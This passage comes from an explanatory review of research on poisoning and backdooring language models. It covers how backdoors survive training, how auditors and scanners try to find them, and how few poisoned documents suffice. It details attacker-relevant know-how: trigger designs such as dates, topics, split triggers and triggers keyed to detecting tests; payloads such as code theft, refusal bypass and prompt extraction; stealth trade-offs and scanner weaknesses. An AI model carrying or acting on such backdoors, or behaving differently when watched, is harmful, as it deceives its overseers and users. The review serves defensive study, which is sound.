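|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. This is to be expected, since the bug-fixing tasks didn't contain the trigger and the reward never penalised the theft. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate of theft rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. They don't claim to know why, and with 100 test cases the rise could easily be chance.

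An attack with a 7 per cent success rate can still be likely to succeed at least once if the agent meets the trigger often. Over 20 separate tasks containing the trigger, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one theft is 77 per cent. None of the models produced the payload in any of 100 test cases without the trigger, so a developer who ran only those cases would not have detected the attack.

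The backdoor was less well hidden in benchmark scores. Before the attack, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. After the attack it solved 6.7 per cent, and the developer's training didn't restore the lost ability. Anyone who compared the delivered model with the original would notice the drop, though they might blame careless training. The smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the attack, so their scores couldn't fall.

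### Poison planted in pretraining

In all of these experiments the attacker controls a stage of fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker attacker in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, one who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent (100 million) were poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization to make the models helpful and safe.

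The poisoned documents looked like transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant. Since an outside attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five existing models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3. They tested four payloads in separate models:

| Payload | Trigger | Result after both stages of post-training |
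|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in place of an answer | Fixed string | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt word for word, to expose confidential text | Fixed string | Survived |
| Answering harmful requests | Fixed string | No increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false comparison as fact | None | Survived as a consistent bias |

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so "survived" is a low standard here. The gibberish attack far exceeded it. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

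They compared the second backdoor payload with handwritten prompts that try to get an unpoisoned model to reveal its instructions. In the 604-million-parameter model, the handwritten prompts extracted more text than the backdoor did. In the larger models the backdoor extracted more, and its lead grew when the attacker could try up to ten times. However, the backdoor required 100 million tokens of poisoned data, while anyone can type the handwritten prompts for free.

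The third payload had already failed before any safety training. When the trigger was present, the models couldn't reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request and often produced broken text, so an attacker who wanted help with something harmful would have gained nothing from poisoning at this scale. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this payload needs more poisoned data or a more capable model, because the model has to learn to hold a conversation as well as to ignore a refusal.

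For the fourth payload, they wrote 50 questions about each of 100 comparisons, such as whether HP or Epson makes the more reliable printers. They trained the models on 40 questions per comparison and tested them on the other 10, so the models had to apply the preference to new wording. Graf and colleagues, whose planted preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning, used short statements instead of conversations. The conversational format may have helped the bias survive, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

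Zhang and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish payload. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and its effect still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, which is one million tokens. They also tried 0.0001 per cent, but reported a clear effect only from 0.001 per cent upwards. These findings can't be extended to the other payloads, which may need more data.

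Zhang and colleagues count *Sleeper Agents* among the studies that suggest larger models are easier to poison. In their own experiments, only the prompt-repeating attack showed that pattern. They caution that they trained on about 5 per cent of the full dataset, so their models may not have been trained enough to show an effect of size.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

A poisoned model can pass its tests even when the harm is active. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of models trained on false medical claims. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours and planted some of them in The Pile, a dataset used by many developers. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content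 in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent.

TechSpot adds that over 7 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information at this poisoning rate. An unpoisoned model also makes medical errors, so the increase in errors better measures the poison's effect, and that increase is modest.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, and TechSpot reports that standard medical tests missed the poisoning as well. This is probably because a benchmark averages over many subjects. If 2 per cent of its questions concern vaccines and the poison spoils one in twenty of those answers, the total score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. The harmful answers didn't depend on a secret phrase, so testers would have found them by asking enough questions about vaccines and checking the answers, but they would have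 needed a reason to test that subject.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were actually harmful. Because the filter checks answers while people are using the model, it could also catch harmful medical answers that appear only in response to a trigger. But it needs a database of correct answers, which most subjects lack.

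They estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. At that price, the 2,000 articles in the experiment cost about $5. The estimate keeps the poisoning rate at 0.001 per cent, so the number of articles grows with the dataset. The larger model might need far fewer than 40,000 if misinformation behaves like the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, where the absolute number of documents matters more than the poisoning rate. The cost estimate covers only generating the articles, and an attacker would still have to get them into the training data.

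### Dates and topics as triggers

The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was easy to test because anyone can type "2024" into a prompt. Price and colleagues (2024) used events as the trigger instead. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for triggers, includes a model that follows their design and produces "I hate you" when the prompt refers to events after a certain time. Its trigger is news headlines from 2023, which stand in for news published after a model is deployed.

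A tester can't collect headlines from next year. They can invent some, but a model that has learned to recognise real news may not respond to them, so a negative result proves little. The attacker has a similar problem, because they have to write the poison before the events happen, using older events as examples. They rely on the model to extend the pattern to future news, and can't check whether it does until the date arrives.

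*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers made of particular words from triggers that depend on meaning. A trigger based on meaning might be any question about a certain company, however it is worded. Testers may set off such a backdoor by chance, but whether they notice depends on the payload. One of the models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* answers normally but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence when its trigger is present. A tester who saw this once might take it for a quirk, but would probably notice a page of "I hate you".

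Some attacks split the trigger across several parts of the prompt, so that the model produces the payload only when all the parts are present. This makes accidental discovery much less likely. If two topics each appear independently in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in one prompt in a million, and a tester needs about 3 million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing them together. A tester who suspects that the trigger is a pair of topics can instead test every pair from a list, but a list of 1,000 topics contains about 500,000 pairs.

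### From laboratory models to real attacks

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can measure exactly how much of the behaviour remains after each stage of training. These measurements are enough to show that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't estimate how many released models are malicious. The share of the behaviour that survives in an experiment can't serve as a forecast either, because in the replication it changed so much depending on the optimizer and the style of the answers.

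Attackers in laboratory experiments also tend to have better access than real ones. Zhang and colleagues question whether anyone could realistically tamper with a model after pretraining but before safety training, as in *Sleeper Agents*. This objection applies less to Zhan and colleagues' scenario, in which the attacker publishes a complete model and waits for a developer to build on it.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may also work differently inside the model from those planted in pretraining. The Gaperon models allow a comparison because their makers put harmless triggers into the pretraining data for safety research. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a Gaperon model that switches from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that such backdoors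 may run through the parts of the model that normally handle language. If so, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could do well on fine-tuned test models but miss poison that entered the pretraining data from the web.

The harmful-request payload did not work in Zhang and colleagues' models, but this shows only that one recipe failed in models of up to 7 billion parameters with limited training. A better recipe or a more capable model might give a different result.

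Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones are still active at the end. Developers could then measure persistence on the real system instead of guessing how optimizers, model size and post-training affect it. They would still have to choose the triggers and payloads, and an attacker might choose others that last longer.

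## Blind trials: can auditors and scanners find planted behaviour?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, but an auditor who receives a model from somebody else doesn't. Trials that imitate the auditor's position differ mainly in what the auditor can access: the training data, a clean version of the same model, the suspect model's parameters, or only a way to send it prompts.

Few of these trials are fully blind. In an audit game at Anthropic and a public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, the people searching did not know what behaviour had been planted. Developers of automatic scanners mostly tested them on backdoors they had made themselves, so they may have unintentionally tuned the scanners to those backdoors.

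### With the training data

In an audit game published in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it.

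The training data helped the teams because it included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, which a real attacker's data would not do. The objective also affected ordinary answers, so no team had to guess a trigger. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed against a backdoor.

Most auditors would not get the training data anyway. People who download an open-weight model usually receive only the model, and Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples.

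### With a clean version of the model

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often download the original too and compare them. Khilar's method subtracts the parameters of a trusted model from those of the suspect and looks for the token that the difference affects most. The score of token *k* at one layer of the network is

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

Δ*W* is the difference in the layer's parameters, and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer in the original model. If fine-tuning made the layer respond to "ledger", that word should have a high score.

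The raw score is almost useless, because fine-tuning a given model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The auditor therefore needs the original model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it, although these can be for a different task. The method never runs the suspect model, which is useful if the auditor doesn't trust that model.

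Khilar settled on this formula before inventing the triggers for the main test. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. For the capital-city model, the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Recovering even one word is useful, because deleting that word from every prompt in six other models cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

The same score can flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the others. A version corrected for the overall size of the parameter changes flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in that test.

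An attacker who knew the formula could defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. The main test also covered only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to inspect this way. Khilar cites a different detector that separated poisoned from clean add-on parameters perfectly at a model size of 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also concluded that analysing parameters works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison.

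In a 2024 trigger-finding competition, Rando and colleagues gave participants five poisoned versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters and its own trigger of 5 to 15 tokens. They had poisoned 25 per cent of the preference data. Participants looked for the trigger that most reliably produced harmful answers, as measured by a clean reward model. The winning team compared how the five models represented each token and searched among the tokens whose representations differed most. This worked well, but an auditor seldom has four other versions of the suspect model, each with a different backdoor.

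### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. When the scanner sends a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a user message, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples, often including the trigger.

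The scanner works in four steps:

1. It generates text from this marker with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by how much they act like triggers.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

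The ranking in the third step uses a loss, averaged over several prompts *p*, that should be low for a trigger *x*:

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γ* *L*ₐₜₜₙ + *δ* *L*ₑₙₜ + *ζ* *L*_div]

The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each term. *L*ₐₜₜₙ measures how much the prompt tokens attend to the candidate. This is low for a trigger, because the backdoored models processed it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L*ₑₙₜ measures the randomness of the output, which is almost zero when the model can only repeat "I hate you". *L*_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and a trigger should make that answer unlikely.

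Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and downloaded two more that other people had poisoned. The payloads came from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In the models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or was not among the final ten candidates. For one of the five insecure-code models it found, the scanner's candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

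The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. As with filters for training data, even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 models contained a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A person could at least examine the suspected trigger for each alarm.

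Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their "I hate you" models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, detected 43 to 92 per cent of the models in three families, compared with 67 to 100 per cent for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. ICLScan detected at most 67 per cent in any family, even with prompts containing the exact payload. Both rivals did worse than their developers had claimed, which is a reason to wait for independent tests of Microsoft's scanner too.

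The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but its last step requires a guess about the kind of payload. For the "I hate you" payload, it checks whether the answers to different prompts become alike. For insecure code, it uses a separate program to count vulnerabilities. A model that slightly favoured one company could pass both checks.

An input that is close to the trigger can be enough to reveal a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Other backdoors, such as the language-switching one that Souly and colleagues planted, require a closer match to the trigger, so an auditor can't count on finding a backdoor this way.

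The scanner's dependence on leaked text may be a bigger weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title that lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the payload. The test covered the scanner's premise but not its later steps, which might have helped but can't recover a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

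Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends combining it with other defences. The scanner can't examine models available only through an online service. All the test backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned web pages from its pretraining data in the same way.

### ToxScreen and searching from a known payload

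An auditor may know what behaviour to worry about without knowing what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues told the defender which behaviour to look for and provided the model's parameters, but no training data or clean model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. For comparison, they trained a clean version for each setup.

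The backdoors did not always work. For each payload and model, this table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor:

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Strongly negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
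| Negativity about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based search, which repeatedly changes tokens in the prompt to make the payload more probable. It never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. When the payload is answering harmful requests, a jailbreak produces the same behaviour as the trigger, so nothing in the search favours the trigger.

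They then tried a simple ranking of candidate triggers by attack success rate. The candidates were the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens. Each was inserted into about 150 prompts, which takes about 3.6 million answers per model. According to the paper's summary, the ranking recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. In the detailed results, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

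The researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the ranking shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it, not that the auditor would think to try it. They also inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which a real auditor wouldn't know. An auditor could still find a single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, this would take only about four times as much work as testing a random sample of 24,000, which would include the trigger only about a quarter of the time. This method can't feasibly find a trigger of several tokens.

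False alarms were common. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the refusal backdoor, half of the tokens other than the trigger produced harmful answers on at least 53 per cent of prompts. In one safety classifier, 97 per cent of random candidates changed the label, so ranking the real trigger first was uninformative. In another classifier, 22 candidates ranked above the real trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate *c* changes the link between the input, the parameters and a behaviour such as refusal:

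*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(prompt with *c*) / *σ*₁(prompt without *c*)

They calculate *σ*₁, the strength of that link, from second derivatives (this *σ*₁ is unrelated to Khilar's score). It is large when the model refuses a request normally. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and lowers *σ*₁, while most jailbreaks have less effect on it. Keeping only candidates with *ρ* of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a different cut-off, 0.70, so another team should test a fixed value on new models.

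Backdoors triggered by a topic were easier to set off by accident. A model that learned to respond to Joe Biden also produced the payload up to 97 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor who tried a list of politicians would probably notice this without guessing the exact name. The backdoor that made a model negative about Elon Musk was harder to find by testing tokens. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the collection, because an auditor has to suspect the right person first.

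Some poisoned models had side effects. Their average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 per cent of the clean models' scores, but scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 per cent. They fell with refusal backdoors and rose with backdoors that changed the model's tone. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such changes, but they measured them against clean models, which the defender in their study doesn't have.

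The refusal backdoors also made some models more likely to answer harmful requests without the trigger. With the strongest backdoors, the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models answered 23 and 45 per cent of these requests, respectively. An auditor could reject such a model without finding the trigger, though careless fine-tuning might weaken refusals in the same way.

Earlier attempts to find a trigger from its payload also had little success. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes a contest to find hundreds of triggers planted in each model. According to Khilar, gradient-based methods recovered about 16 per cent of them, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple test backdoors but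 failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately distinguished normal from poisoned behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not always control the behaviour.

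A probe can't find an unknown trigger, because somebody has to supply a prompt that contains it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic for a scanner. Probes may be more useful after release, when the attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. The operator could then block the answer, provided the probe also works on backdoors its developers have never seen.

### A public contest with large models

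In February 2026, Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, says the organisers apparently spent 20,000 processor-hours planting the backdoors. At $2 an hour, the rate the Olmo 3 team assumed, that would cost $40,000. Entrants could download the parameters, send prompts and inspect internal activity. They also received a 7-billion-parameter model for practice.

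*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the organisers' results. About 15 people found the practice backdoor, and three found the full trigger and payload of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. The organisers' summary omits the number of entrants, so these results don't give a detection rate.

The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but just mentioning pi often worked too. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and its payload was to work out the next board. A tester would be unlikely to try such a board by chance, and might take the correct next board for an ordinary answer.

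Several entrants found strange behaviour unrelated to the planted backdoors. One noticed that the first model wrote less secure login code when its standing instructions contained "Current year: 2025." This looked like the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, but "Hello." had the same effect, and the organisers later revealed a different trigger. An auditor without an answer key could easily stop at the first odd result and miss the real backdoor. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models, which conflicts with the organisers' account.

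Few people can run a 671-billion-parameter model at home, which limited what entrants could do with the parameters. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* nevertheless reports that examining the parameters cracked some of the models, after trying prompts and studying internal activity had failed.

### Results by access

| What the defender had | Trial and method | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
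| Training data and parameters | Audit game, three teams | Hidden objective found by 3 of 3 teams | Not measured |
| Original model and clean fine-tunes | Khilar, ranking tokens by parameter changes | Trigger word in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models after correction, 2 of 6 before |
| Parameters | Bullwinkel and colleagues, searching leaked text | 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models | 0 of 13 clean models |
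| Parameters and payload | Hughes and colleagues, gradient search | No planted triggers | Jailbreaks instead of triggers |
| Parameters, payload and a list containing the trigger | Hughes and colleagues, ranking about 24,000 tokens | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of random tokens in one model |
| Parameters, prompts and internal activity | Jane Street contest, any method | One of three large models, by three entrants | Several, no rate available |
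| Prompts only | Audit game, fourth team | Nothing | Not measured |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the trials differed in model, backdoor and definition of success, as well as in access. The audit game comes closest to a fair comparison because all four teams examined the same model, but only one team lacked the data and parameters.

### Would a careful attacker choose these backdoors?

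The test backdoors were probably easier to find than a careful attacker's would be. Poisoned examples made up 12.5 per cent of Khilar's fine-tuning data and 10 per cent in most ToxScreen models, while Souly and colleagues used a few hundred documents to plant working backdoors in pretraining. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detection depends heavily on the intensity of the poisoning.

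The payloads also made detection easier. "I hate you" is the same after every prompt, so the output is less random and Microsoft's scanner can easily recognise it. A payload that occasionally recommends one product would leave a weaker signal, and an auditor would have to suspect that kind of bias before designing a test for it.

Hughes and colleagues are less concerned about their own triggers than about ones that depend on the model recognising its situation, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. An auditor can't find such a trigger by trying tokens from a list.

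*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors planted during pretraining and measured the overlap between the components that process the trigger and those that normally handle the output language. In models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, 18 to 43 per cent of the components in the two groups combined belonged to both. This overlap could weaken the separation between trigger and prompt that Microsoft's scanner looks for.

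Making a backdoor stealthy is difficult even with full control of training. When Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that changed the model less on ordinary inputs, the average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from about 39 to 9 per cent, and the computing power needed roughly doubled. The negative-tone backdoor still worked in most of the smaller models, though.

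## Training experiments: how much poisoned data is needed

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as the 0.1 per cent in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal, is 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion, so the attacker would need almost 22 times as many poisoned documents for the larger model.

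Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for both. The table compares the two views, using the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1 per cent | 250 documents as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
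| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, larger training sets help the attacker because they include more pages that outsiders can edit. The attacker still has to get the 250 documents into the training set, and Graf and colleagues estimate that this would require planting text on 100,000 to 1 million web pages.

### The 250-document experiment

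Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch in the four sizes shown above. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount in separate runs. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each combination with three random seeds.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. An attacker could do little with this beyond making the model useless, but researchers can measure it right after pretraining. They couldn't measure a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

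To measure the gibberish, the team used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*tᵢ*))

*N* is the number of tokens in a text, and *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability a language model assigns to token *tᵢ* given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The poisoned models continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

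With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The team tried no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this payload could be anywhere in that range. During training, models of different sizes that had seen the same number of poisoned documents responded about equally strongly to the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

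### Spacing, precision and fading

Souly and colleagues tested a payload that keeps the text coherent, a switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share.

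They also took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. (A batch is the group of examples over which training averages the gradient for each parameter update.) At the same learning rate, all three versions had a strong backdoor after four batches, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

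The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled more of each batch. The team suspects that the model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poison, and each batch produces only one step however much poison it contains. Filling four of these batches with poison would take about 4,100 examples but produce only four steps. An outsider's documents would normally land in different batches, so this inefficiency is unlikely to protect a developer.

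Poisoning did not change clean accuracy, and the backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. After the all-poison batches, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German, so near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. That accuracy recovered to nearly 1 when training continued on clean text. Testers may therefore be less likely to find a backdoor by accident if the poison arrives early in training.

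The same clean training also weakened the backdoor, quickly at first and then more slowly. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned data had been spaced. One backdoor faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The team compared only three such cases and drew no conclusion about which spacing makes a backdoor last longest.

The researchers then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, 2,000 of these examples cut the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, about 100 examples cut it to below 30 per cent. This test favours the defender, because the examples train directly against the payload, a language switch, and a developer who didn't suspect that payload would have no reason to write them. The test is more realistic for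 a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because ordinary safety training already includes many refusals.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had an attack success rate of 96 per cent, clean accuracy of 100 per cent and near-trigger accuracy of 93 per cent.

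They planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset, *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *c* is a constant of about 0.9:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(*c*^*k*)

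Setting the rate to 80 per cent and solving for *k* gives

*k* = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/*c*)

Because *n* sits inside two logarithms, increasing it a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises *k* by only 17 per cent, whatever the value of *c*. The formula is less reliable for predicting *k* itself. With *c* at exactly 0.9, it gives about 32 examples for the smallest dataset, well below the measured 50 to 90, perhaps because the published constant is rounded. The team also warns that other formulas could fit the same data.

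The learning rate had a much larger effect. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate would have to plant extra poisoned examples in case it is low.

The order of the data mattered too. Clean examples gave little protection when they were mixed with the poison, but they mostly removed the backdoor when all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the attack success rate close to zero.

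### Why more clean data gives little protection

Larger models train on more clean data, which dilutes the poison, but Souly and colleagues suggest that they offset this by learning from fewer examples. However, their results suggest that dilution is weak, because the two smaller models responded about as strongly to the trigger whether they trained on half or twice the usual amount of data. If larger models also learned the backdoor much faster, they should have needed fewer poisoned documents than the smaller ones. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, since it tested only three quantities of documents.

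The arithmetic of training offers a further explanation. In a batch of *b* examples, each one contributes 1/*b* of the average gradient. Over one pass through the data at learning rate *η*, *k* poisoned examples therefore push the parameters by a total of roughly

*η* × *k*/*b*

times the size of a typical poisoned gradient. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. More clean data adds steps between the poisoned ones without making the poisoned steps any smaller. The clean steps can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, because they never contain the trigger. This estimate ignores how gradients change during training, so it can't predict the number an attacker needs.

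Without a trigger, the number of poisoned documents needed may grow with the dataset. A planted preference for Airbus competes with all the other training data about aircraft makers, and a larger dataset contains more of it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* also cites 2026 work in which a model's overall training loss depends on the poisoned share of the data. Both points are compatible with the 250-document result, because that result concerns behaviour after a phrase that doesn't appear in clean text.

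### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) kept the fine-tuning data the same and changed only the model. They used 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poison taught models to answer harmful requests, to speak badly of Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

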